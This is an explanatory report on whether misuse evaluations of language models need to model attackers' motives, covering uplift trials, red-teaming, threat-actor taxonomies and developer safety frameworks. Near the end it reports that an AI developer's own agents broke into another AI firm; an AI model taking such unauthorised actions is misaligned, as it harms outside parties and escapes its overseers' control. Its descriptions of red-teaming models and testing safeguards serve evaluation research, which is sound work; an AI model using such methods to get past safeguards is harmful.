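# Whether misuse evaluations of language models must model misusers' motives to predict real-world harm

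## What misuse evaluations measure and what they leave out

A misuse evaluation is a test meant to show how far an AI model could help a person cause deliberate harm. Most involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and the best-known ones cover biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Developers run some before they release a model, and government institutes and academic groups run others. The results influence whether a company releases the model, to whom, and with what protections.

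Suppose a new model does very well on the VCT, a set of 322 questions that PhD-level virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. A health official, or the manager who must approve the release, wants to know whether more people will be hurt because the model is available. To judge that from the score, they would also need to know whether anyone wants to start an outbreak, whether such a person would choose this method over a simpler one, whether the model would answer that person's questions, and whether that person could obtain the materials and finish the work. A low score would make the official's judgment easier, but it would not settle everything either.

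### Three forms of test

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes the three main forms of misuse evaluation. Automated tests give the model questions or computer tasks and score the results, with no human user involved. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A human uplift trial gives one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools such as web search, then compares their performance.

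Automated tests are cheap and repeatable, but they do not capture how a real user asks, fails, and asks again. Red-teaming captures some of this, but according to Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, it usually ends as soon as harmful content appears. It therefore does not show whether a user could have done anything with that content, or whether the same user could have got as far with a search engine. Uplift trials are designed to answer the second question. Vaccaro and colleagues want these trials to add a condition in which the model works alone, because otherwise a good result from the assisted group might mean only that people copied the model's answer.

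Researchers running uplift trials cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they set a safe task that resembles the dangerous one and hope that performance on one predicts performance on the other. How well it does so is an empirical question, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as one of the hardest parts of the design.

In their usual form, all three are capability evaluations, which measure only what the model, or a person using it, can do. They set the user's motive in advance. A volunteer in a trial works on the task because the researchers assigned it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a set of draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, the US standards agency, advises evaluators to give a red team a clearly defined task and incentives to complete it. The attacker in the test is therefore always willing and always wants the very thing being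 tested, so every result is implicitly conditional on somebody trying.

### Uplift, marginal risk and safeguards

Uplift is the gain in a person's ability to do a task with the model, compared with the tools they already have. Vaccaro and colleagues express it as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it),

so that a value of 1 means no gain and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well. Where people without the model cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and the ratio runs to infinity. Vaccaro and colleagues read that case as a warning flag, since the model has then turned someone incapable into someone capable. The ratio is easy to understand and allows comparison across quite different tasks. It also hides the starting point. A rise from one success in a thousand to five in a thousand gives the same 5 as a rise from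 10% to 50%, and a decision-maker would hardly treat the two alike.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what already exists without it. It is closely related to uplift, and people often conflate the two. Zhang describes how evaluators take the difference between the groups in an uplift trial as evidence of what the model contributes to real-world risk. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute defines risk as a combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the size of that harm. That probability depends on whether anyone tries to cause the harm. Uplift can therefore be large while marginal risk is close to zero, if nobody who would gain from the help wants to use it.

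Safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans also affect what a user gets from a model. Testing the model without these safeguards can therefore give very different results from testing the product that customers use. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that red teams consider testing both. The difference matters less for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because users can remove the refusals and the developer can no longer monitor users or cut off their access.

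### The person behind the request

Security analysts use the term "threat actor" for a person, group or state that might deliberately cause harm. The term covers everything from a lone amateur to an intelligence service, so evaluators narrow it with a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what steps, and to what effect.

Motive, goal and intent describe different parts of an attacker's thinking, though people often use the words interchangeably. A motive is the reason an attacker acts, such as money, ideology, revenge or attention. A goal is the outcome they want from the attack. Intent is a decision to cause a particular harm. Capacity is separate from all three and means the skill, money, equipment and time a person can bring to the attack. The US Department of Homeland Security's risk lexicon (DHS, 2010) likewise has separate entries for intent and capability.

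A chemist with twenty years in industry who could make a poison but doesn't want to hurt anybody has high capacity and no motive, goal or intent to cause harm. A man who knows no chemistry and has just lost his job may be furious with the company that employed him. His motive is revenge, and he may also have a goal, such as making his old manager suffer. He has no intent unless he decides to act on it, which he may well never do.

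If both were given the same model, a trial of people like the chemist would probably find little uplift, since she can manage without help. A trial of people like the man who wants to get back at his manager might find a great deal. We couldn't tell from either result which of the two will hurt someone. His goal is also so narrow that expert help with a contagious disease is of no obvious use to him.

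The same contrast underlies a prominent warning about AI and biological weapons. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, suggests that ability and motive may currently be negatively correlated, because people with the training to release a plague usually also have promising careers and a lot to lose. He fears that a capable model will break this correlation by giving a "disturbed loner" the abilities of a PhD virologist. His claim concerns both how much ability the model supplies and how many such people there are, but a capability evaluation can only address the ability.

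Recent work has tried to describe the assumed attacker more explicitly, mostly in terms of capacity. Zhang proposes that evaluators describe every threat actor by six attributes: skill in handling AI models, existing expertise in the harmful field, group size and structure, available equipment and facilities, money, and time horizon (how long the actor can keep working on the project). He set out to classify the capacities that would help an adversary do harm with AI, so the scheme excludes motive by design. Time horizon is the attribute closest to motive, since how long people will keep working on a task depends partly on how badly they want the result.

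*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 post from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the image of ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor, and the ladder is what that actor already has, to which a model may add rungs. The image explains well why one model can pose different risks in the hands of a novice, an expert and a state, but it too leaves out whether the actor wants to cause the harm.

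The U.S. AI Safety Institute goes further, stating that misuse risks are "not a function of the model alone" and result in part from malicious actors' motivations, resources and constraints. Its advice on risk assessment includes considering how many such actors there may be and how willing they are to do harm, but that section gives no method for doing so. Its catalogue of measurement techniques mainly covers ways to test capability.

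### Four meanings of "predict harm"

It helps to write the relationship down. For any one kind of attack,

expected harm per year = attempt rate × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm done by a success,

where the attempt rate is the number of attacks tried in a period, whether or not they succeed. Capability evaluations bear mainly on the middle term, and sometimes on the last. DHS usage already contains the same split. In an annotation that IADC Lexicon's *Vulnerability (degree)* reproduces, the department explains that analysts of deliberate attacks commonly measure vulnerability as the likelihood that an attack succeeds "given that it is attempted".

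The first term can greatly change the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten people a year attempt a certain attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.1 a year. A new model then triples the chance for anyone who uses it. If none of the ten uses it, the expected number stays at 0.1. If they all do, it rises to 0.3. If the prospect of success also draws in twenty new people who use the model, it rises to 0.9. The uplift ratio is 3 in every case. This example also assumes that the trial measured the whole attack. Most trials measure only a step or two, and a large gain on one step does little if the attacker remains stuck at another.

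Whether capability evaluations "predict harm" therefore depends on what kind of prediction someone wants. At least four kinds are relevant, and the answer may differ for each.

The most modest claim a misuse evaluation can support is a *ceiling*, which says that the model cannot add more than a certain amount of harm, whoever uses it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that weak performance on one step of a dangerous task can strongly indicate that the model will do badly on the whole task. This inference needs no information about motives, but it does need evaluators who tried as hard to get results out of the model as a real attacker would. It also has a small gap, because a model that gives no useful help might still persuade more people to try, and the test bounds only what each attempt can achieve, not how many attempts there are.

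A test can set this kind of upper limit only while models fail it, because a pass shows only that one obstacle is lower. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang also reports that in the same month Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The company warned that it might soon be impossible to clearly rule out its next threshold.

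A regulator comparing products may want a *ranking*, which orders models by how dangerous they are without estimating how much harm any of them will do. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework built for this purpose. It tests twelve commercial models in the chemical and biological domain on three measures: how much hazardous knowledge a model discloses in multiple-choice questions, how well it resists a persistent automated attacker, and how usable its output is once it complies. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the more resistant ones did not produce less usable material when they complied. So the measures gave no single order from safest to most dangerous, and Jin and colleagues decline to add the scores together.

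Jin and colleagues used another language model to do the grading. Its scores were 23.8 points higher than those of three human experts on resistance and 18.4 points higher on usable output, both on a 100-point scale. It preserved the experts' ordering fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.63. They therefore use the grades to rank models, not to measure absolute risk, and they state that dangerous capability does not measure realized harm, which depends partly on the user's intent. Even a sound ranking of models would match a ranking by harm only if similar people with similar aims used each model.

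Release decisions more often depend on a prediction of marginal risk, meaning whether harm will rise after the model is released and by roughly how much. The success term alone can't provide this prediction, as the invented numbers above show, because the model may change the attempt rate or may never reach the people who make the attempts. Vaccaro and colleagues propose statistical models that would save a good deal of time by estimating a new system's uplift from its scores on cheaper public tests, but they would still predict only uplift.

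The most demanding prediction is the absolute level of harm, meaning how many attacks of a given kind to expect next year and how many victims. Someone planning hospital capacity or pricing insurance needs such a figure. It requires all three terms of the product, in real units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, identifies the step from demonstrated capabilities to risk estimates as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical weapons. It adds that evaluators usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might use several, and that it is unclear whether current evaluations overstate or understate the risk. A test score cannot substitute for a forecast of the level of harm when even the direction of its error is unknown.

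There are broadly two views on what to do about this. Some argue that evaluators should concentrate on capability, because given enough people, someone will eventually have the motive, and reluctance to use the model for harm is what Amodei calls "flimsy protection". Others argue that the amount of harm depends on who wants to cause it and what they are trying to achieve, so evaluators who want to predict harm must also study attackers' motives, goals and choices.

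## Arguments for and against testing capability alone

### Capability times intent

Defence analysts argued about this long before anyone tested a language model. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published an article on Cold War disarmament, and Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces to it a formula that analysts still use:

threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent.

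Singer's formula multiplies capability by intent, so the threat is zero if either is zero. A government sees no threat in a neighbour that lacks either an army or hostile plans. Singer wanted to reduce capability, and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat ended because the hostile intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell. The formula has no units and both terms are estimates, so it works better as a reminder to consider both than as a calculation.

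Military doctrine in those years focused almost entirely on capability. Smith's *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence*, an early paper for the CIA's in-house journal, says that an intelligence officer lists every course of action that the enemy is physically able to take and that would affect the commander's mission. Strict teaching forbids him to leave one out because it seems unlikely. The CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith, explains that the commander then studies his own options against each enemy capability in turn. He can then pick a plan that holds up against all of them, without guessing which one he will face. A wrong guess could be disastrous, as it was in the autumn of 1950. United Nations forces advanced through North Korea on the assumption that China would stay out of the war, and they had no defences ready when it attacked in force.

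Smith thought that the rule could not work for a whole government, which has far too many foreign capabilities to prepare for. Britain was able to conquer Iceland, which would have affected American security, but no analyst spent time on the possibility because the conquest would have served no British aim. Analysts writing national estimates therefore had to leave out courses of action that a country had no reason to take, that its leaders could not bring themselves to take, or whose drawbacks would be too great. But Smith warned that a country's aims can change even when its government does not, so analysts should be very sure before leaving anything out for such reasons.

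Smith distinguished gross capabilities, what a country could do if nobody opposed it, from net capabilities, what it could do despite opposition. Policymakers needed to know the net capabilities. In Smith's terms, a misuse evaluation measures a gross capability when it tests a model without its safeguards, on a task that no police, wary suppliers or spam filters obstruct.

In practice, American analysts mostly studied what they could count. *Watching the Bear*, the CIA's history of its work on the Soviet Union, reports that virtually all collection and analysis went into estimating Soviet capabilities. Analysts still made judgments about Soviet intentions all the time, but these were more often unstated assumptions than explicit conclusions.

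The dispute came back in 2001, when the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* announced a "capabilities-based" approach. The department could not know who would threaten the United States decades later, but it thought it could anticipate the means they might use, so planners would concentrate more on how an adversary might fight than on who it might be. Colonel Michael Pietrucha, writing in USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015), called this intellectually lazy because it spared planners the work of studying a real enemy. By then Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, had already returned to planning mostly against specific, current dangers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?*

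CSIS's *Bad Idea*, a 2017 commentary, calls the dispute between threat-based and capability-based planning largely false. In the 1990s the Pentagon had planned around two scenarios: a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. The reformers wanted a wider range of scenarios, but they still had to assess threats to choose them.

Developers test whether a model can help someone spread a disease, but not whether it can help someone kill a neighbour's hedge, though it probably can. That choice already depends on a view of what attackers might want and how bad it would be. Zhang makes the related point that automated tests, red-teaming and uplift trials each rely on different assumptions about the threat actor, which limit what the results can support. All capability testing therefore involves some assumptions about attackers, and the disagreement is about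 whether evaluators need to know anything more about attackers once they have chosen a harm to test for.

### Reasons to leave motives out

If a model can't help with an attack, it doesn't matter who is asking or why. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses this argument. The company's staff identify plausible ways someone could cause severe harm with a model, build tasks that serve as proxies for the capabilities those attacks would need, and decide what score would mean that misuse could occur. If the model scores below that threshold, they argue that misuse is implausible and that no mitigations are necessary. They call this an "inability" safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe.

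Testing capability alone is especially well suited to rare, severe harms. Shah and colleagues point out that developers must decide how to address such harms before they happen. There may be no past attacks from which to estimate how often people will attempt them, but developers can still test whether the model can do the task.

Shah and colleagues call the simplest version of the argument naive, because a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers did. To compensate when they test safeguards, they give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, raise a similar difficulty for tests of AI agents, which is that an attacker might build better software for running the model than the evaluator used. Evaluators can at least partly answer both objections by putting more effort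 into their tests.

The same answer doesn't work for an objection about coverage, because a ceiling applies only to the harms that evaluators thought to test. Google DeepMind's staff draw up their list by asking which kinds of threat actors might be involved and what they would do with the capability. If the staff misjudge what attackers want, a model may score zero on every task and still be useful to them for something nobody tested. Once a model succeeds at the tasks, the ceiling is gone and developers have to show that their safeguards work. Shah and colleagues say red-teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

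For models that pass, a common reason to ignore motives is that nobody can observe them. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026), a proposal for deciding which requests a model should refuse, holds that one generally cannot deduce a user's true intent from the request. A thief and a security consultant may type the same question. Motives can also change quickly. An employee who is content when a model's weights are published in March may be furious by June and can still download them.

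This is a good argument against relying on a model to judge each user, but a weaker one against studying attackers as a group. A motor insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash without knowing which ones. *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI Snake Oil, also argues that motives are easier to judge in hindsight. Someone reviewing an account after the fact may have hundreds of requests to go on, and perhaps an actual attack, while a model has to judge one request at a time.

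Capability is not always easier to measure than motive. In the 1950s the United States badly overestimated the Soviet missile force, even though estimating it was a matter of counting hardware. The Pentagon's argument from uncertainty also concerned threats decades away. A company that expects to replace its model within a year needs to consider only near-term attackers, though anyone who publishes a model's weights has to think further ahead.

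Another argument starts from the number of users. With enough of them, some will have any motive one cares to name, so evaluators may as well assume a willing attacker. If N people use a model and a share q of them would use it for a certain attack, then

expected number of attackers = N × q,

and, if users decide independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Say that a model has 500 million users. If one in 100 million would attempt the attack, the expected number is five, and the chance of at least one is above 99%. If the share is one in 10 billion, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance is about 5%.

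So the argument works well for common motives such as greed but much less well for rare ones, and one has to know roughly how rare a motive is to tell whether the argument applies. The share q is also smaller than the share of people with the motive. Many people want revenge on somebody, but far fewer want to take it by this particular method, and fewer still would keep at a difficult project for months. Large user numbers therefore make it important to estimate the number of willing attackers, as some numerical risk models try to do.

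The number of attackers may also be a poor predictor of the amount of harm. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* states that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage and that much of the risk comes from a few highly capable groups. If so, whether the model helps those groups matters more than whether a few of its millions of users are hostile. The many-users argument is more convincing when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. In that case, a developer deciding whether to build any safeguards may only need to know that there is probably at least one attacker.

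The last argument for capability alone is the most ambitious, because it offers a forecast. Let A, p and H stand for the three terms of expected harm: attempts, chance of success and harm per success. If a model raises the chance of success from p₀ to p₁ and changes nothing else, then

harm after ÷ harm before = (A × p₁ × H) ÷ (A × p₀ × H) = p₁ ÷ p₀.

The number of attempts cancels, so an evaluator who doesn't know whether there are ten attackers or ten thousand can still predict that harm will double, which would be enough for many decisions. This works only if A and H are the same before and after the release and attackers benefit as much as the people in the trial.

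### What a score leaves open

Lukošiūtė and Swanda, of the technology company Cisco, argue that a capability score covers only part of a risk assessment. Such an assessment normally identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how bad the consequences will be. A researcher who picks a capability to test has identified a hazard, and the model's score gives some indication of how often an attack using that capability might work. How often anyone will try the attack depends on whether attackers adopt the model.

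Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect different attackers to adopt an AI tool for different reasons. Criminals who want money are likely to use a tool that cuts their costs. Both they and politically motivated groups have reason to use one that lets them attack many targets at once. Opportunists with little skill need one that is easy to use. Attackers are also more likely to adopt a tool if it helps them get past existing defences, or at least doesn't make them easier to catch. Two models with the same capability score could therefore spread among different people if they differ in price or ease of use.

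A capability can be real, published and alarming for years without many people wanting to use it, as adversarial examples show. These are inputs, such as images, that someone has subtly altered so that a machine-learning system misreads them. Researchers have studied them for more than a decade, and the 2013 paper that started this work has more than 18,000 citations. Researchers have shown that the technique might fool self-driving cars and malware detectors. Lukošiūtė and Swanda nonetheless report a striking absence of documented cases in which criminals used the mathematical form of the technique to do harm in a working system. People who want to fool a camera usually do something simpler, such as wearing a mask. This is only one example, however, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda chose to make their point, and successful attackers aren't always found out.

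Attackers may also want something other than what the test measures. Many researchers have tested how convincing a model's phishing emails are, meaning emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's 2012 argument that some scammers write obviously suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply and the scammer wastes no time on those who would see through the fraud later. A model that writes more believable emails may be less useful to this scammer. But a spy who needs one particular official's password wants an email that a careful person would believe. Evaluators therefore cannot tell whether writing more believable emails makes a model more dangerous without knowing which of these people will use it.

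Lukošiūtė and Swanda offered this as one possible reason why attackers seemed slow to use models for phishing in early 2025. Records of misuse since then are better evidence on that question, but the reasoning about mismatched tasks holds whatever they show.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by looking at a model alone. A phishing email, they write, is just an email, and the harmful part is the web page or attachment behind it, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The same applies in biology, they argue, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology. To spread disinformation, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add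 the misleading context himself. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included nonconsensual sexual images of adults, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person depicted consented. Many developers ban all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the tradeoff is worthwhile because this restricts legitimate users much less than a ban on emails would.

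*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts a number of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but rejects their general rule that safety is not a property of the model. It argues that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or setting, so blanket statements either way don't help. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor still support a form of capability evaluation. They want red teams to give early warning of what the best-equipped attackers could do with the newest models, so that others can prepare defences. They object to treating the result as settling whether the model is safe.

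Their argument is also compatible with the ceiling argument. Context makes no difference when a model can't do something, but it matters once the model can, because the same answer may go to a student or to a murderer.

Some of the essay's factual claims are now dated. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that information on creating pathogens was readily available online and that the hard parts were getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. The 2026 CSIS post on ladders and gates cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute that leading models beat experts at some troubleshooting tasks in biology and chemistry, which is help that a search engine doesn't give. The post agrees, however, that a model cannot supply biological materials or replace the physical experiments. It calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible route to harm.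 By that standard, a high score on a step that was not a constraint is little evidence of danger.

### One hundred attackers

In an invented example, 100 people each attempt a certain kind of attack once a year with a 1% chance of success, so one succeeds on average. A company then releases a model that doubles the chance to 2%, and all 100 people use it, so two succeed on average. With 10 attackers the expected number would have risen from 0.1 to 0.2, and with 10,000 it would have risen from 100 to 200. An evaluator who had measured only the doubling would have correctly forecast the proportional change in every case.

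But better odds may lead more people to try. Suppose 50 others had wanted to carry out this attack but thought it hopeless, and now decide to try because the model can help them. There would then be 150 attempts, each with a 2% chance of success, and three expected successes. Harm from this kind of attack would triple, although the evaluator predicted that it would double.

Whether total harm has tripled depends on what the 50 newcomers did before. Perhaps they used to attempt another attack that did equal damage and worked 4% of the time, and they switched because the new one is cheaper. In that case, their old attack produced two successes a year before the release, and the attack they switched to produced one. The second attack now produces all three, so the model has changed how people attack but not the total number of successes.

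In another version, there are still 100 attackers, but half of them never use the model. Fifty attempts with the model at a 2% chance of success and 50 without it at 1% give 1.5 expected successes. Those who avoid the model may trust another method or worry that the company keeps records. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the risk of account suspension or prosecution might deter some people from misusing models that a company hosts.

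The model may also not help with the step that stops most attackers. Suppose 100 attackers each need a workable plan and a material that is hard to get, and anyone with both will succeed. The evaluators test only planning, and they find that the model doubles the number of attackers who can write a workable plan, from 20 to 40. If the only attacker who can get the material is a trained chemist who could already write the plan, the number of successful attacks stays at one after the model's release.

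A model can still increase the number of successful attacks when a necessary material is scarce, if it helps people who have everything else they need. If five of the 100 attackers could get the material, but only one of those five could write the plan, then a model that enabled one more of the five to write it would double the number of successes.

| What happens after the release | Attempts | Expected successes | Change |
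|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 use the model | 100 | 2 | doubles |
| 50 more people join them | 150 | 3 | triples |
| Half of the 100 never use it | 100 | 1.5 | rises by half |
| The real obstacle lies elsewhere | 100 | 1 | none |

All four results come from one formula, if each success does the same amount of harm as before:

change in expected successes = a × (u × r + 1 − u).

Here a is the number of attempts after the release divided by the number before, u is the share of attempts that use the model, and r is the factor by which the model raises its users' chance of completing the whole attack. An uplift trial can at best estimate r. Treating r as the change in harm assumes that a and u are both 1.

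Both of these assumptions can be wrong and the forecast still right. If there are 150 attempts and only 50 of them use the model, the expected number of successes is 50 × 2% plus 100 × 1%, which is two. The forecast of a doubling would come true, but that would not show that the attackers had behaved as the evaluators assumed.

Capability alone predicts the proportional change in harm only if the number of attempts, the attackers' choice of method and the obstacles they face are each either unaffected by the language model or already known. The harm from each success must also stay the same, and it may grow if the language model lets people aim at larger targets. Formal models of attackers' choices are one way to estimate how the number of attempts and the choice of method might change.

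These conditions are most likely to hold for a modest improvement to a tool that attackers already use. If a gang of fraudsters has used one chatbot for a year and moves to its slightly better successor, last year's attempts are a reasonable guide to this year's. The conditions are least likely to hold for a model that lets untrained people do what only specialists could do before. The main worry then is that people who had never tried will start trying, and if no untrained person has ever succeeded, evaluators have no earlier rate to multiply.

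## What published safety frameworks assume about misusers

### From watching forums to setting thresholds

In 2019 OpenAI looked for people who might be planning to misuse its model GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. It released four versions over nine months, from smallest to largest, so that it could study the risks of each before releasing the next.

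*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little skill who might be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier was people who could program well enough to build a malicious product such as a spam tool. The top tier was highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as teams working for a government. Solaiman and colleagues thought people in any tier might want money, a political result or chaos.

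OpenAI's staff watched websites and anonymous forums whose users had a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, but no direct misuse and only a few explicit plans. Those who discussed it seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the launch. The lack of visible misuse was one of their reasons for releasing the two largest versions, so evidence about what people intended affected a release decision. They acknowledged that the method could miss governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

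When OpenAI introduced the much larger GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers were still watching such forums and had seen no successful misuse. Professional threat analysts also told them of no discernible change in how state-backed groups operated. The researchers considered what would make a language model attractive to an attacker, such as low cost and ease of use. A disinformation bot that wrote coherently 99% of the time would still need a person to catch the other 1%, which limited how far anyone could scale it up. This reasoning about incentives could explain why people with a harmful aim and a capable model might not use it, which a test of the model's writing could not explain.

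Developers' current policies start from capability instead. OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December and later explained that it had wanted a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning its response. Such frameworks became common among large developers after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Zhang describes them as if-then commitments, under which a company whose model crosses a capability threshold applies protections it chose in advance, such as restricting the model to verified users.

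The harms of most concern had also changed, from spam and fake news to rare, severe attacks. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that the company can learn about existing risks from experience with past models, but that it may need significant safeguards against harms that nobody has yet caused.

### The attackers in twelve frameworks

Zhang collected every description of a threat actor from the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one by 21 April 2026. He looked at cyberattacks and at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI describe no actor for either. Anthropic describes several for CBRN weapons and none for cyberattacks.

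The other descriptions mostly concern education, skill and resources. Amazon describes a cyberattacker who might have an undergraduate's understanding of the subject. Microsoft distinguishes experts with a PhD from people with some scientific education. Meta also considers group size, from small cells of low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups of highly skilled people. Several developers use terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

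Magic, a company that builds AI coding tools, gives the most specific description of a misuser. The attacker it describes has the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, spends three months and $1 million on computing, and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could design a test from this description because it specifies the attacker's skill, budget and time. But few undergraduates have $1 million to spend, so the attacker probably has a backer, and the description omits the backer's motive. A backer who wants a ransom needs the attack to leave the victim able to recover, unlike one who wants a long blackout.

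Zhang's main complaint is that companies say they want realistic tests but describe the attacker only vaguely. For example, if a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred tries, whether that should count as a success depends on how many tries the attacker has the time and money for. Zhang is concerned with resources, but the same companies are even vaguer about motive. In the phrases he surveys, the closest thing to a motive is a word such as "malicious", "determined" or "terrorists".

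OpenAI's thresholds describe misusers' skill but don't specify what share of them a model must enable. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, objects that "High" could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 1,000 novices who wanted to create such a threat, the model would newly enable an expected 0.1 in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

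Beside its "High" threshold, OpenAI lists the risk that non-state actors will commit biological or chemical terror attacks more often. Although this risk is about the frequency of attacks, the threshold concerns ability, and OpenAI gives no number there for how many novices would want to attack.

There is little sign that this approach has since changed. In August 2026, *Closing the Gap* (Heath, 2026) compared the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none treated terrorism as a separate risk area, though OpenAI's mentioned terrorists among the possible users of CBRN weapons. In the same month, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework because its own AI agents had broken into another AI firm and a new model had come close to the critical level in cybersecurity. Neither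 reason involved new evidence about human misusers. OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is likewise organised around containing models, testing their alignment and protecting against misuse at scale.

OpenAI was also still using its capability levels that month. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers. Vetting considers who the user is, but OpenAI adds it as a safeguard after it has rated the model.

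### Six capacities and no motive

To replace vague descriptions of attackers, Zhang proposes a grid in which an evaluator chooses one tier, or a range of tiers, for each of the six attributes.

| Attribute | Tiers, from least to most capable |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI models) | Basic: writes prompts; Intermediate: runs own copy of a model; Advanced: builds software around models; Expert: alters a model's weights; Pioneer: does what nobody has done before |
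| Prior domain knowledge | Uninformed; Aware: can follow protocols; Educated: can plan an approach; Skilled: can troubleshoot alone; Authoritative: has mastered the field |
| Organizational capacity | Siloed: one to four people; Group: up to 12; Specialized: up to 30, with defined roles; Structured: up to 100, with a central command; Institutional: more than 100 |
| Operational infrastructure | General: publicly available resources; Privileged: access through an institution; Dedicated: own purpose-built facilities; Extensive: large, lasting facilities |
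| Financial capacity | Minimal: under $1,000; Low: to $50,000; Moderate: to $1 million; High: to $10 million; Substantial: above that |
| Time horizon | Impulsive: under a day; Expedient: to a week; Deliberate: to a month; Sustained: to six months; Enduring: longer |

Zhang based the money and time tiers on past cases. In a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all fell in the Low money tier or below. The attacks of September 11 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which puts them in the Moderate tier. For time, he used American terrorism cases, though only 272 of 1,360 had usable dates. He also used data on how long hackers stayed inside a network before someone noticed them. He treats these as rough guides, since the terrorism data cover preparation and the hacking data cover an attack already under way.

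Suppose a bookkeeper at a shipping firm runs a language model on her own computer and knows enough about computer security to follow instructions. She works alone, has a login to the firm's systems and $4,000 in savings, and is willing to spend three months on a project. In Zhang's terms, she is Intermediate, Aware, Siloed, Privileged, Low and Sustained.

The bookkeeper might want to steal money to pay off a debt, in which case she needs to go unnoticed for as long as possible. She might want to prove to a newspaper that the firm dumps waste at sea, so she needs documents and has no reason to damage anything. Or she might hate the owner and want to halt the business, and not much care whether anyone catches her. The same profile fits all three cases, and it would also fit a colleague who has no wish to harm the firm. An evaluator could use it to choose participants and decide how long to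 give them, but not to decide which task to set. The task matters because a model might be very good at helping with one of the bookkeeper's projects and useless for the others.

The grid allows 12,500 profiles if the evaluator picks one tier for each attribute. None includes a motive, because Zhang set out to classify only capacities. He does not separately argue that motives are unimportant. He introduces his work by calling for closer links between capability tests and methods that study attackers' "strategies, objectives, and constraints", though his attributes cover the constraints in detail and omit the objectives.

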